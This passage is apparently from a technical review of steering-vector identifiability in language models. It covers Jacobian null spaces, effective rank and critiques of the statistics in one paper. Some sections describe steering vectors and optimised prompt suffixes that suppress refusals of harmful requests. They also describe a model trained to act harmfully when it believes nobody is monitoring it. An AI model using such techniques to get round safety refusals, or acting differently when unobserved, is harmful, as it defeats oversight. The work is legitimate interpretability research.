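The formula gives all six printed fractions when d = 1,000. The corrected fractions are larger, so the mistake didn't exaggerate the result, but it is another reason not to rely on the headline figure of 94%.

The same paper contains some evidence that most directions are not null. In one test, Venkatesh and Kurapath steered with v, then added a random vector orthogonal to v and of equal length, and measured how far the logits moved. Based on calculations from their table, the extra vector moved the logits 54% to 105% as far as v had. A null vector wouldn't have moved them at all. Being orthogonal to v is different from being null. In the toy model, for example, (1, 3, 0) is orthogonal to v and changes the logits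 by (1, 3).

### Measuring the Jacobian itself

Two other papers of 2026 try to measure how many directions affect the output. Both use the same definition of effective rank, which starts from the eigenvalues of a matrix such as JᵀJ, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. Each eigenvalue belongs to one direction and equals the squared size of the change in the logits when the experimenter pushes the activation by a length of 1 in that direction. If pᵢ is each eigenvalue's share of their total, then

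effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Ten equal eigenvalues give an effective rank of 10. If one of the ten is far larger than the rest, the effective rank is close to 1, even though all ten are nonzero.

Averaging JᵀJ over the toy model's two prompts gives a matrix with eigenvalues of about 2.40, 1 and 0.10. None is zero, so the matrix has an exact rank of 3 and, as before, no direction is null for both prompts. Yet its effective rank is only 2.06. A low effective rank therefore shows that the effect is concentrated in a few directions, but not whether the other directions have a small effect or none.

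Wang and colleagues measure effects on the model's predictions instead of its logits. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a small push δ, they show that

KL divergence ≈ ½ δᵀGδ

The matrix G resembles JᵀJ but gives more weight to tokens with higher current probability. It also ignores any change that raises all logits equally, since such a change does not affect the probabilities. With only two tokens, the approximation reduces to ½p(1 − p)c², where p is the probability of "thanks" and c is the change in the difference between the logits. The same c has about 25 times as large an effect at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.99, so G depends heavily on how concentrated the model's probabilities already are.

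They computed G separately for each prompt. These are the median effective ranks:

| Model | Layer | Effective rank | Share of d |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, d = 768 | 3 | 18.2 | 2.4% |
| | 6 | 28.6 | 3.7% |
| | 9 | 116.5 | 15.2% |
| | 11 | 131.0 | 17.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, d = 4,096 | 8 | 4.25 | 0.10% |
| | 16 | 5.63 | 0.14% |
| | 24 | 4.45 | 0.11% |
| Qwen3-8B, d = 4,096 | 6 | 3.15 | 0.08% |
| | 18 | 4.54 | 0.11% |
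| | 27 | 6.07 | 0.15% |

The GPT-2 figures are more informative because Wang and colleagues calculated the full spectrum of eigenvalues for that model. For the two larger models they used a 50-direction approximation, so the measured effective rank could not exceed 50, or 1.2% of d, even if the true value was higher. The choice of prompts probably lowered the effective rank further. The steering experiments use positions where the three most likely next tokens are all forms of suitable verbs and have a combined probability of at least 70%. When so few tokens share most of the probability, few directions can change the prediction much.

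Measurements on a wider range of models also suggest that the effect on a single prompt is concentrated in a few directions. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a modified Jacobian has extremely low rank in models from 3 to 70 billion parameters, measured on a single sentence about a bridge.

None of this shows whether different prompts have the same weak directions. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) defines a more directly relevant quantity, causal dimensionality (κ), which is the effective rank of the average of JᵀJ over prompts. This averaged matrix is suitable for testing Proposition 1 because it maps a direction to zero only if J does so on essentially every prompt.

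For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B they estimate κ at about 1,990 out of a possible 2,304, or 86%. That would leave little room for a shared null space. But they didn't compute the matrix, which would take around 2,300 backward passes through the model for each prompt. They inferred κ from sparse autoencoders of seven sizes, in these steps:

1. Estimate how strongly each autoencoder feature affects the output, using a first-order approximation on 200 prompts.
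2. Set a threshold that the top 2% of features pass in the smallest autoencoder, which has 16,384 features. That is 328 features.
3. Keep the threshold fixed and count the features that pass it in the larger autoencoders, up to 1,048,576 features.
4. Fit a curve that levels off to the counts, and take its ceiling as κ.

The counts were 328, 240, 171, 532, 488, 763 and 1,427. Sarkar and Deka fitted the curve to the last four. The count nearly doubles at the final step, so the data don't show where the ceiling is. The 95% interval runs from 0 to 4,225, well past the maximum possible value. They call 1,990 an order-of-magnitude figure and trust the ratio to d more, which was 77% with a second type of curve. But both ratios are extrapolated from the same few counts.

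Counting features also differs from counting dimensions, since several features can point in nearly the same direction. With another set of autoencoders, whose features were active more often in the larger ones, the count reached 28,801, over 12 times d. Sarkar and Deka attribute this high count to the difference in how often features were active, and rely on the set that controls for it. In a synthetic test with 50 known causal directions, their autoencoders recovered none in any of 24 runs.

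The constant κ they report across eight layers follows from their method. At each layer they reset the threshold so that 2% of features passed, which always gives 328. Only the threshold carried information, and it fell 20-fold between layer 1 and layer 23. This drop shows that the estimated effects weakened with depth, but it does not show how many dimensions had an effect.

The estimates range from about 0.1% to 86% of d, but they don't contradict each other. A few directions could dominate on each prompt but differ between prompts, so that together they cover most of the space. The true κ could also be much lower than 1,990. Computing the averaged JᵀJ for a small model such as GPT-2 Small would do much to resolve this, and it looks feasible because Wang and colleagues already computed exact Jacobians for that model.

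Averaging JᵀJ, rather than the Jacobians themselves, is the right way to find null directions across prompts, because squared effects can't cancel. If a push raises a logit by 1 on one prompt and lowers it by 1 on another, the average Jacobian maps it to zero even though it affects both. Ostrow and colleagues warn that an average Jacobian need not behave like any of the Jacobians that went into it. In four open models, on prompts ranging from news to Python code, they found that the singular values of the average Jacobian differed visibly from those of the individual Jacobians. This shows that the model's response varies with the prompt, but singular values alone don't show whether the weak directions vary too.

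### Null directions and near-null directions

Wang and colleagues describe the concentration they find in terms of near-null directions, where a push has a small effect, rather than exactly null ones, where its first-order effect is zero. This distinction determines how far v′ can differ from v. Additions to v along an exactly null direction can be of any length, at least within the linear approximation, which is why Proposition 1 gives "infinitely many" distinct vectors. If the direction is only near-null, the length of the addition is limited.

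That length follows from the formula for KL divergence. Suppose an observer can't detect a divergence below 0.01. Along a direction where G has the eigenvalue λ, an addition of length s produces a divergence of ½λs², so it goes unnoticed as long as

s < √(0.02/λ)

The limit is 0.14 for λ = 1 and 141 for λ = 0.000001, though the formula is unreliable for long additions, so 141 only indicates scale. The vectors that count as equivalent to v therefore form a long, thin region around it rather than an infinite line. A more sensitive measurement shrinks this region, and each additional prompt shrinks it along any direction that has an effect on that prompt. In GPT-2 Small, the eigenvalues fall by more than six orders of magnitude within the first few hundred directions, so on a single prompt the region is extremely long in hundreds of the 768 dimensions.

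Near-null directions also explain why cosine similarity poorly predicts whether two vectors have the same effect. Wang and colleagues compare any steering vector with the one that achieves the same change in a concept with the smallest KL divergence. If the difference e between the two lies entirely outside the k strongest directions of G, the extra KL divergence is at most half the (k+1)th largest eigenvalue times the squared length of e. A vector can therefore point in a very different direction from the best one and work almost as well. A difference of the same length along one of the strongest directions could add a lot of KL divergence.

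Steering vectors can have the same effect on a target concept but different effects on unrelated tokens. Wang and colleagues steered verbs from one form to another, such as from "run" to "runs", and adjusted each method until the target form had the same share of the probability. They then measured the KL divergence among all tokens unrelated to the concept. On GPT-2 Small, vectors from a standard difference-of-means method disturbed those tokens 1.42 times as much as the paper's own method (median over cases), and vectors from Turner and colleagues' method 6.52 times as much. The gap became insignificant in the deepest layers tested on the two larger models, so the importance of the choice of vector also depends on the layer.

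In *Shaped SAEs*, Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) averaged the Jacobian from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B to its final layer over 1,000 prompts and ranked the 2,304 directions by the strength of the average response. They then removed the weakest third, 768 directions, from the activations. On a scale where 100% is the intact model's accuracy at predicting text and 0% is its accuracy with the whole activation set to zero, the model scored 95% with the removal at layer 12 and 92% at layer 20, whereas removing exactly null directions would have left it at 100%.

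So removing these directions does have an effect, though a small one given how many there are. Part of the loss may come from directions whose effects cancel out in the average. Noroozi and colleagues raise this possibility when they say that a quiet direction may matter in specific contexts. Part may also come from the size of the intervention, because removing everything the activation contains along 768 directions can change it much more than adding a steering vector does.

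A weaker version of Proposition 1 still holds. On any prompt, relatively few directions affect the output strongly and many affect it weakly, so an experimenter can usually change v moderately in the weak directions without noticeably affecting the next token. Tests of finite precision on a limited set of prompts therefore can't determine v exactly, and finding that v works doesn't justify concluding that the model uses exactly this vector.

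The stronger claim, that infinitely many vectors match v on every prompt and at every strength, has support only in special cases such as GPT-2's constant shift. The weaker version doesn't imply that unrelated vectors would work as well as v. The near-equivalent vectors it provides are all v plus a component that barely affects the output, so they share nearly the same effective part of v. If two vectors steer equally well but don't share that part, the null-space argument can't explain why.

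## Experiments on different vectors with the same effect

The null-space argument doesn't show how different two vectors with the same effect can be in practice. Venkatesh and Kurapath tested this by adding random vectors to a steering vector and checking whether the model's text changed. Their tests differ between versions of the paper and are weaker evidence than its abstract suggests. Better evidence that several directions can work comes from researchers who deliberately searched for them.

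### Adding a random vector to a steering vector

An early version of the paper tests Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct at layer 12 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at layer 16 on formality, politeness and humour. The procedure for each trait was:

1. Compute v as a difference of means over 50 pairs of prompts, such as a request for a professional message and a request for a casual one.
2. Draw a random vector and remove its component along v. The result, v⊥, is orthogonal to v.
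3. Steer with v and with v + v⊥ at α = 1 on 100 new prompts, generating ten replies per prompt for each vector.
4. Score each reply from 0 to 1 with a formula that looks for words typical of the trait and for features of style such as sentence length.
5. Repeat with other random vectors.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also steered with v⊥ alone. These are the results with ten random vectors:

| Model | Trait | Cohen's d between v and v + v⊥ | Correlation between their scores | v⊥ alone, relative to v |
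|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Formality | 0.075 | 0.285 | 100.4% |
| | Politeness | 0.092 | 0.414 | 100.6% |
| | Humour | 0.072 | 0.044 | 100.5% |
| Llama | Formality | 0.096 | 0.192 | 96.8% |
| | Politeness | 0.085 | 0.347 | 100.4% |
| | Humour | 0.119 | 0.016 | 95.9% |

The last column ranges from 95.6% to 101.5% when the runs that used five random vectors are included. The abstract on the website of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, is titled *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* and gives this result as 95–100% of the original efficacy.

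Version 4 reports average d values of 0.119 and 0.131 for the two models. It also compares vectors from two extraction methods, which received similar scores even though their cosine similarity was as low as −0.54.

### What Cohen's d measures

Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group:

d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

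Suppose replies steered with v score 0.62 on average and replies steered with v + v⊥ score 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.20 within each group. Then d is 0.1. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If the scores have bell-shaped distributions, a random reply from the group with the higher average outscores a random reply from the other group 56% of the time at d = 0.2 and 69% at d = 0.7.

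Venkatesh and Kurapath treat d below 0.2 as negligible and as confirming that the two vectors are equivalent. But d measures a difference relative to the spread of the scores, not relative to the effect of steering. Suppose that the unsteered replies in the example above also average 0.60. Then d between v and no steering would also be 0.1, so d would count as negligible even though adding v⊥ had cancelled the entire effect of v.

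Sampling noise also affects the reported values. They are all positive, so they are probably averages of absolute values, which are above zero even when the distributions being compared are identical. Two sets of 100 scores from the same distribution give an average absolute d of about 0.11, and two sets of 1,000 give about 0.04. The values in the table lie between about 0.07 and 0.12. Measuring how much of that is noise would require comparing v with itself on fresh replies, and the early version does not include that comparison.

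Venkatesh and Kurapath say that equivalent vectors should give a small d and a high correlation between scores, but the highest correlation is 0.414 and two are close to zero. These low correlations aren't good evidence against equivalence, because scores from two runs with the same vector v would also correlate weakly if most of the variation came from random sampling of the text.

### When doing nothing scores 100%

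The last column of the table looks like the most remarkable result. Taken literally, it means that a random direction makes text as formal, polite or funny as the corresponding vector does.

A more likely explanation is that the percentages compare raw scores. The paper describes the column as the efficacy of v⊥ relative to v but gives no scores for unsteered text. If efficacy means the average score, then two vectors that both do nothing will match perfectly. Here is an invented example:

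| | Score | Share of v's raw score | Share of v's improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.80 | 98% | 0% |
| v⊥ alone | 0.80 | 98% | 0% |
| v | 0.82 | 100% | 100% |

On this reading, the column mostly shows that steering barely changed the scores. If random vectors leave the score unchanged, v raised it by less than 5% even in the most favourable case (1/0.956 ≈ 1.046). In four of the six rows with ten random vectors, v scored slightly lower than v⊥ alone.

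The literal reading, that random vectors have 100% of v's effect, also would not support the null-space argument. Proposition 1 predicts that a null vector used alone has 0% of that effect, so the random vectors would have to be steering the model through some other mechanism.

One check is whether the scores rise with α. Venkatesh and Kurapath steered for formality at α = 0, 0.5, 1 and 2, and report that the scores for v and v + v⊥ never differed by more than about 0.02. In Qwen the limit was 0.022, which they describe as a deviation of less than 2.5%, implying a formality score of about 0.9 where the gap was largest, close to the maximum of 1. They report how closely the two curves agree but not how far either rises from α = 0, where both interventions add nothing and have to agree. If the unsteered model already scored about 0.9, no vector could have raised the score much.

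### How far the random vector turns v

Even with a good measure of formality, the test would show little if v + v⊥ pointed in almost the same direction as v. In version 4, v⊥ has length 1 in the tests that score text. If v has length 1, adding v⊥ turns it by 45 degrees, but the angle falls to 5.7 degrees if v has length 10 and to 2.9 degrees if it has length 20. Two vectors 3 degrees apart should have nearly the same effect under almost any theory of steering.

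The early version has a related problem because it scales v⊥ so that v + v⊥ is about as long as v. Adding an orthogonal vector always increases the length, so v⊥ must be small compared with v. Keeping the length within 1%, for example, limits the angle between the sum and v to about 8 degrees. Rescaling the sum afterwards would allow a larger angle, but the description doesn't include this step.

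The comparison between two extraction methods avoids this difficulty, because a cosine of −0.54 corresponds to an angle of about 123 degrees. It could be evidence that very different vectors steer equally well, provided that both do steer. Reversing the signs would help to check this, because if v and v′ both raise politeness, −v and −v′ should both lower it. If all four vectors give the same score, the measure isn't detecting steering.

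### Larger differences on other kinds of prompts

Venkatesh and Kurapath also extracted and tested vectors on four kinds of prompts: the standard templates, new topics such as medicine and law, new genres such as tweets and academic writing, and prompts about refusals and ethical dilemmas. The early version of the paper reports 24 values of d from these tests, across two models and three traits. They range from 0.21 to 0.63, all above the paper's 0.2 cut-off for equivalence.

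The paper's summary of these results also contains errors. It reports an average of 0.35, with 88% of the values below 0.5. In the paper's table, the average is 0.37, and 17 of the 24 values (71%) are below 0.5.

Both experiments use the standard templates, but their results differ. For formality in Qwen, d was 0.075 in the main test and 0.44 in the second experiment. The early version doesn't give the number of replies scored for each value there. With only ten scores per group, noise alone would give an average absolute d of about 0.37, so the larger values could come from real differences between the vectors or from a small sample.

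In version 4, a test with three kinds of prompts gives d near 0.7 for two traits, which is much closer to a conventionally large effect than to a negligible one. Venkatesh and Kurapath conclude from their results across prompts that non-identifiability is a robust geometric property. The measurements don't support this. Large values of d are evidence against equivalence if they are accurate, and little evidence either way if they are noisy.

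### The logit test

Measuring logits avoids the problems of scoring text. In this test, v⊥ is as long as v, so adding it turns v by 45 degrees. In version 4, steering Qwen towards formality moved its logits by a distance of 43.73. Adding v⊥ then moved them by 40.93, or 94% as far, so v⊥ was far from null.

These distances cover the whole vocabulary. Qwen2.5-3B has about 150,000 tokens, so a distance of 43.73 would mean a change of only 0.11 per token if all tokens changed equally. The change may be concentrated in a few relevant tokens, but the figure is also consistent with steering at α = 1 having little effect.

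Venkatesh and Kurapath nevertheless interpret the logit results as support for equivalence, because they compare v⊥ with a random vector used in a different way. Their ratio is

R = distance between the logits under v and under v + v⊥ / distance between the logits under v and under a random vector

The random vector has the same length as v and replaces it, whereas v⊥ is added to v. In the early version, R ranges from 0.49 to 0.90. The paper concludes that orthogonal additions preserve the output better than random directions do, but v⊥ is itself a random direction, so the difference must come from how the test uses the two vectors.

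Geometry predicts this result. Moving from v to v + v⊥ changes the activation by v⊥, which has length |v|. Moving from v to a random vector of the same length means removing v and adding the random vector. In thousands of dimensions the two are almost orthogonal, so the length of the change is √2|v|. If the logits respond about equally to all directions, then

R ≈ |v| / √2|v| = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71

The six ratios in the early version average 0.70. This prediction is arithmetic and doesn't appear in the paper.

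The calculation can also allow for v having a stronger or weaker effect than a random vector. Suppose that v moves the logits by b and a random vector of the same length moves them by a, in unrelated directions. Then

R ≈ a / √(a² + b²)

| Effect of v compared with a random vector (b/a) | Predicted R |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Half as large | 0.89 |
| Equal | 0.71 |
| Twice as large | 0.45 |

For Qwen's formality, the values 40.93 and 43.73 should give a denominator of 59.9 and an R of 0.68. The same arithmetic predicts the distance to the random vector's logits to within about 7% in nine of the ten rows of version 4's table, and to within 15% in the other.

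So R is below 1 whenever v has any effect, and a low R means that v affects the logits more strongly than a random vector does. Llama's formality vector had the lowest ratio in the early version, 0.49. By this formula, it moved the logits about 1.8 times as far as a random vector of equal length. This is evidence that the vector is unusual and does not show that many other vectors could replace it.

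The early version also reports that steering with v and with v + v⊥ led to the same next token 81% to 96% of the time. These figures also need a baseline, because the first word of a reply is often predictable. If steering with v leaves that word unchanged 93% of the time, 93% agreement between two steered runs is unremarkable.

### Hundreds of orthogonal vectors that produce code

An informal experiment in 2024 searched more directly for orthogonal vectors with the same effect. It used Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, whose activations have 2,048 entries, and started with a vector at layer 8 that made the model answer ordinary requests with Python code. It then used gradient descent to search for a second vector, orthogonal to the first, that would reproduce the average activations the first vector produced at layer 16 on one prompt. Each later vector had to be orthogonal to all the earlier ones.

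The search produced more than 800 mutually orthogonal vectors that mostly made the model write code, occasionally in a language other than Python. Roughly the first 700 gave next-token probabilities very close to those under the original vector. Judging from sampled text, the effect also carried over to other prompts. Later vectors mostly produced refusals, or answers to requests that the model normally refuses.

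The experiment controlled the angle between the vectors exactly but not their length. The original vector had length 7, while the new ones needed lengths of about 20. When the experimenter scaled some of the new vectors down to length 7, they no longer made the model produce code.

The two-token model from the previous section shows how such vectors could arise. In that model, v = (3, −1, 0), and n = (1, 1, −1) has no effect on the logits. The vector v − 5n = (−2, −6, 5) is orthogonal to v but changes the logits by the same amount, (3, −1). It is about two and a half times as long as v because most of its length has no effect. Orthogonal vectors can therefore share the component that changes the logits, so their existence doesn't show that the model has several representations of a concept.

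A single effective direction might account for all 800 code vectors. The squared cosines between one direction and a set of mutually orthogonal vectors can't add up to more than 1. For 800 vectors, this limits the typical cosine to about 0.035, so a vector of length 20 would have a component of only about 0.7 along the shared direction. If this explanation is right, adding a vector of length 0.7 in that direction should be enough to make the model write code.

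The average of the 20 orthogonal vectors produced a refusal instead of code, and it worked only after the experimenter scaled it back up to the length of the individual vectors. This doesn't fit the idea that a shared component produces the code, because averaging keeps that component while largely canceling the rest. The later layers probably respond nonlinearly, turning different inputs at layer 8 into similar activations at layer 16. A follow-up check on an unrelated prompt supports this, since activations at layer 16 were closely aligned under most of the code vectors but much less so under random ones.

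### Vectors trained on a single prompt

In other experiments, researchers trained each vector on one prompt and tested it on many. They trained 24 vectors at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B-it to stop the model from refusing harmful requests. Half of the vectors made a compliant opening more likely, and half made the usual refusal less likely. The best vector worked on 96.9% of the test requests, but only three of the 24 worked on more than 70%.

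On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one such vector worked on 93.1% of requests. Starting the model's reply with a compliant phrase, without steering, worked on 30.0%. This suggests that the vector does more than make the model begin with that phrase.

A third experiment used a model that other researchers had trained to choose harmful actions when its prompt implied that nobody was monitoring it. The best vector, trained on a single prompt where the model behaved well, changed 93.4% of good choices to harmful ones when added. Subtracting it changed 83.4% of harmful choices to good ones. The vector had much less effect when the model had already made the choice it pushed toward, so it wasn't reversing every answer.

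Vectors trained on different prompts had low cosine similarity with one another. This suggests that several directions can produce the same behaviour, but the 24 refusal vectors differed greatly in how well they worked. Showing that different vectors are equivalent would require the cosine similarities among the successful ones and a comparison of their effects at matched strength.

The experimenters also tested points on the straight line between two refusal vectors, and these did no worse on the training objective. This could be because a whole region of vectors is suitable, or because the two vectors share one component that produces the effect. Even orthogonal vectors can share a component. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, but they and every point between them have a first entry of 1.

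### Several directions for refusal

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used stricter controls. Arditi and colleagues had controlled refusal with one difference-of-means direction, and Wollschläger and colleagues asked whether others existed in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. They trained a direction r on three objectives:

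- Ablating r makes the model answer harmful requests.
- Adding r at one layer makes the model refuse harmless requests.
- Ablating r leaves the model's answers to harmless requests unchanged.

The last objective controls for side effects, because a direction could also stop refusals by disrupting the model more generally. On TruthfulQA, Gemma 2 2B scored 55.8 without intervention, 51.4 with the trained direction ablated and 47.8 with the difference-of-means direction ablated. Across models, the trained directions lowered scores on this test by about 40% less than the difference-of-means directions did. Directions that were added or subtracted had the same length as the difference of means, so extra length can't explain the trained directions' success, although it might explain that of the code vectors.

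They then trained sets of orthogonal vectors b₁, b₂ and so on, such that every combination with non-negative weights also controls refusal. These combinations form a cone. With two vectors, the cone contains b₁, b₂ and every direction between them. To test each cone, they sampled 256 directions from it and ablated them one at a time. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model tested, although more of the sampled directions worked poorly as the dimension increased. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models supported higher-dimensional cones.

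A model with only one refusal mechanism could still have a cone of refusal directions. Suppose refusal depends only on the activation's component along one direction u. Five orthogonal vectors can each have a cosine similarity of about 0.45 with u, so adding any positive combination of them would increase refusal.

Ablation is a harder test for this explanation. If an activation contains only u, ablating a vector with a cosine of 0.45 to u removes just 20% of it. Real activations contain other content too, which can make ablation remove more. Take u = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8):

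| Activation | After ablating b | Share of the component along u removed |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | (2.56, −1.92) | 36% |
| (4, 5) | (0.16, −0.12) | 96% |

In the second row, the activation's unrelated content (5) increases its component along b. Ablating b therefore subtracts a larger vector, which removes almost all of u. So a direction only partly aligned with u could still pass the ablation test. Requiring that answers to harmless requests stay the same makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because pushing a harmless request further away from refusal may not change the answer.

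Wollschläger and colleagues trained a refusal direction orthogonal to the difference-of-means direction, then ablated each direction separately on 128 harmful requests. Ablating either one weakened the other in later layers. Orthogonality only guarantees that ablating one direction leaves the component along the other unchanged at that point, and a later block can still read one direction and write to the other.

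They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions satisfy it if ablating either one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged at every layer. They added a term to the training objective that penalizes such changes, and found several refusal directions that barely affected the difference of means or one another. Ablating these directions stopped refusals significantly more often than ablating random vectors, though each new direction tended to work less well than the ones before it.

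In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several of these directions together worked better than ablating one, and ablating four or more had a higher success rate than ablating the difference of means. Ablating several differences of means from different layers gave no such improvement. The gain suggests that the directions affect partly different things, because ablating equivalent copies of one vector together should add little.

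Prompts could also change at least one of these directions. Wollschläger and colleagues used an optimiser to find text that, when appended to a harmful request, weakened the first independent direction in the activations. In 36% of cases, the added text stopped the model from refusing, about as often as ablating the direction did. The optimiser also selected for text that made the model comply, so the experiment doesn't show that weakening this direction was the only reason the model stopped refusing.

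These results are good evidence that the difference of means isn't the only direction that controls refusal, but weaker evidence that the directions work through separate mechanisms. The independence test covers only the last token position, and two directions could pass it while feeding into the same later computation. Wollschläger and colleagues also note that they trained all their directions on the same target replies. They generated the replies to harmful requests by ablating the difference of means, so the search favoured directions that reproduce its effects.

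### How to test whether two vectors are equivalent

A sound test first shows that v works. The experimenter scores unsteered text, then text steered with v at several strengths α, including negative ones. The score should rise and fall with α, and the unsteered score should leave room for change in both directions. Random vectors of the same length serve as a control.

The experimenter then chooses v′ at a stated angle to v and reports both lengths. A series of angles is more informative than one, because it shows how quickly the effect disappears as v turns. Each vector gets the same length or its own best strength, and the report says which. The main result is the share of v's improvement that v′ retains:

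retained effect = (score with v′ − unsteered score) / (score with v − unsteered score)

A vector that does nothing now gets 0% instead of 100%.

Before looking at the results, the experimenter decides how large a difference would still count as equivalence. Suppose that unsteered text scores 0.40 and v raises this to 0.70. A tolerance of one tenth of the improvement is 0.03. The experimenter then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference between v and v′, and declares them equivalent only if the whole interval lies between −0.03 and 0.03:

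| Independent replies per vector | Observed difference | Cohen's d | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.023 to 0.043 | Undecided |
| 800 | 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.006 to 0.026 | Equivalent within the tolerance |

The example assumes a standard deviation of 0.20. Cohen's d is the same in both rows, but only the larger experiment can establish equivalence. The calculation has to use prompts as its units, because replies to the same prompt aren't independent observations. Comparing v with itself on fresh replies checks that the test can establish equivalence when it exists.

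Two vectors with similar scores for one trait can differ in their other effects, so the experimenter also measures fluency, performance on unrelated tasks and the KL divergence between the predictions under v and under v′. That divergence can be interpreted only by comparing it with the divergence between the predictions under v and those without steering. The experimenter must repeat all the measurements on several kinds of prompts with the same two vectors. Venkatesh and Kurapath instead extracted a new pair for each kind, which tests whether near-equivalent pairs are common but not whether one pair stays equivalent across prompt types.

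If v′ passes, splitting both vectors can help explain why. The experimenter computes Jacobians on a separate set of prompts and uses them to split each vector into a strong part, along directions that strongly affect the logits, and a remainder, along directions that affect them weakly. If the null-space argument is right, v and v′ should have nearly the same strong part, which should steer as well as the whole vector, and the remainder should do almost nothing alone. If the strong parts differ and each still steers the model, the two vectors work in different ways.

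## Extra evidence that could single out one vector

If tests of a model's output can't fully determine a steering vector, an experimenter needs further assumptions or measurements. In Proposition 2 of version 1 of their paper, Venkatesh and Kurapath name four conditions that they say would make steering vectors identifiable: independent concepts, sparsity, data from several environments, and consistency across layers. They left testing the proposition to future work, and version 4 no longer contains it. Their proofs for environments and layers also don't establish the proposition, because they concede at the end of each that the condition doesn't guarantee a unique vector. The conditions are still worth examining as ways to narrow the choice.

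### Independent concepts

Independent component analysis (ICA) separates mixed signals, such as two voices recorded by two microphones. Applied to a language model, it treats each activation as a sum:

h = z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + noise

Here z₁ might be how formal a text is and z₂ how polite it is, and v₁ and v₂ are the directions to recover. Without a further assumption, the activations don't determine them, because the same sum can also be written as

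h = (z₁ + z₂)v₁ + z₂(v₂ − v₁) + … + noise

This version makes v₂ − v₁ the politeness vector, but requiring the amounts to be independent rules it out. Suppose that separate coin tosses set z₁ and z₂ to 1 or −1. Whenever z₁ + z₂ is 2, z₂ must be 1, so the two amounts in the second version, z₁ + z₂ and z₂, depend on each other. A theorem from 1994 shows that only one set of directions gives independent amounts, apart from their order and lengths. It requires that at most one amount has a bell-shaped distribution and that no direction is a combination of the others.

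Independence is doubtful even in the paper's experiments, because two of the three traits are formality and politeness, and formal text tends to be polite. Venkatesh and Kurapath call the independence assumption an idealisation. An experimenter could choose prompts in which the two traits vary separately, but activations also carry many other concepts that nobody has labelled or balanced.

Unlike Proposition 1, which compares logits, ICA analyses the activations themselves. This means it can recover a direction even if the later layers ignore part of it, but also that it doesn't show which part affects the output.

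### Sparse vectors

A vector is sparse if most of its entries are zero. The proposed method considers all vectors with the observed effect on the logits and picks the one whose entries have the smallest total absolute value.

In the two-token model, (3, −1, 0), (4, 0, −1) and (0, −4, 3) all change the logits by (3, −1). The absolute values of their entries add up to 4, 5 and 7, so the method picks the first, which has the smallest total. But all three are equally sparse, with two non-zero entries each, and the method is wrong if the model actually uses (4, 0, −1). It would succeed if the model used a sparser vector such as (0, 0, 2), which is the only vector with a single non-zero entry that changes the logits by (2, 2).

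The proof relies on a theorem about recovering sparse signals. If the true vector has at most s non-zero entries, the theorem requires J to stretch all vectors with up to 2s non-zero entries by nearly the same factor. This requirement is hard to reconcile with measurements in which a few directions dominate the response on each prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath say that the property typically doesn't hold automatically, and that experimenters would have to check it or choose prompts that make it hold.

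There is also no clear reason for a steering vector to be sparse. The individual entries of an activation needn't correspond to concepts, and a difference of means usually has no entries that are exactly zero. It is more plausible that the vector combines only a few of the directions in a sparse autoencoder. However, the classical guarantees for recovering such directions require them to be nearly uncorrelated. In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025) doubt that this holds for related concepts such as truthfulness and harmlessness.

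### Several environments

A formality vector computed from academic prompts may include technical jargon, while one from business prompts may include a professional tone and one from legal prompts precise wording. Suppose that the first entry represents formality and the others represent these extras:

| Prompts | Vector | Cosine similarity with pure formality |
|---|---|---|
| Academic | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 0.89 |
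| Business | (2, 0, 1, 0) | 0.89 |
| Legal | (2, 0, 0, 1) | 0.89 |
| Average of the three | (2, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.96 |

Averaging shrinks whatever differs between environments. The proof uses a stricter method, invariant risk minimisation, which searches for features for which the same predictor is best in every environment. The proof assumes that the environments differ enough, that the concept has the same effect on the output in all of them, and that no hidden factor influences both the environment and the outcome. The second assumption is doubtful because J varies with the prompt.

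Even if the assumptions hold, the method recovers the concepts only up to an invertible transformation. For example, it could return "formality plus politeness" and "formality minus politeness". One can calculate both concepts from this pair, but neither combination is itself one of the concepts. Venkatesh and Kurapath therefore say that the method finds a representation that transfers between environments, but not necessarily a unique one.

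Anything that accompanies formality everywhere, such as longer sentences, would also remain in the vector. A component that has no effect on the logits in any environment could remain too. According to another appendix in version 1, extra prompts don't help if they all share the same null space. In its example, every prompt tests the same 3,200 of 4,096 dimensions.

### Consistency across layers

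The remaining condition concerns vectors at successive layers. It assumes that

v at the next layer ≈ W × v at this layer

Venkatesh and Kurapath describe W as the weight matrix connecting the layers, but a transformer has no single matrix of this kind. The nearest equivalent is I + B, where B is the block's Jacobian.

They argue that a null vector at one layer generally stops being null at the next, which would expose it in the output. With W = I + B, this is wrong. At the last token position, the activation at layer 10 can affect the next token's logits only through the activation at layer 11. The chain rule therefore gives

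J at layer 10 = (J at layer 11)(I + B)

If J at layer 10 maps v₀ to zero, then J at layer 11 maps (I + B)v₀ to zero. The vector may change as it passes through the block, but it still has no first-order effect on the logits.

An experimenter can nevertheless see the difference by reading the activation at layer 11. Take v = (3, −1, 0) and v′ = (4, 0, −1) again, and suppose that the block between the layers copies the first entry of the change into the third:

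| | v | v′ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change at layer 10 | (3, −1, 0) | (4, 0, −1) | (1, 1, −1) |
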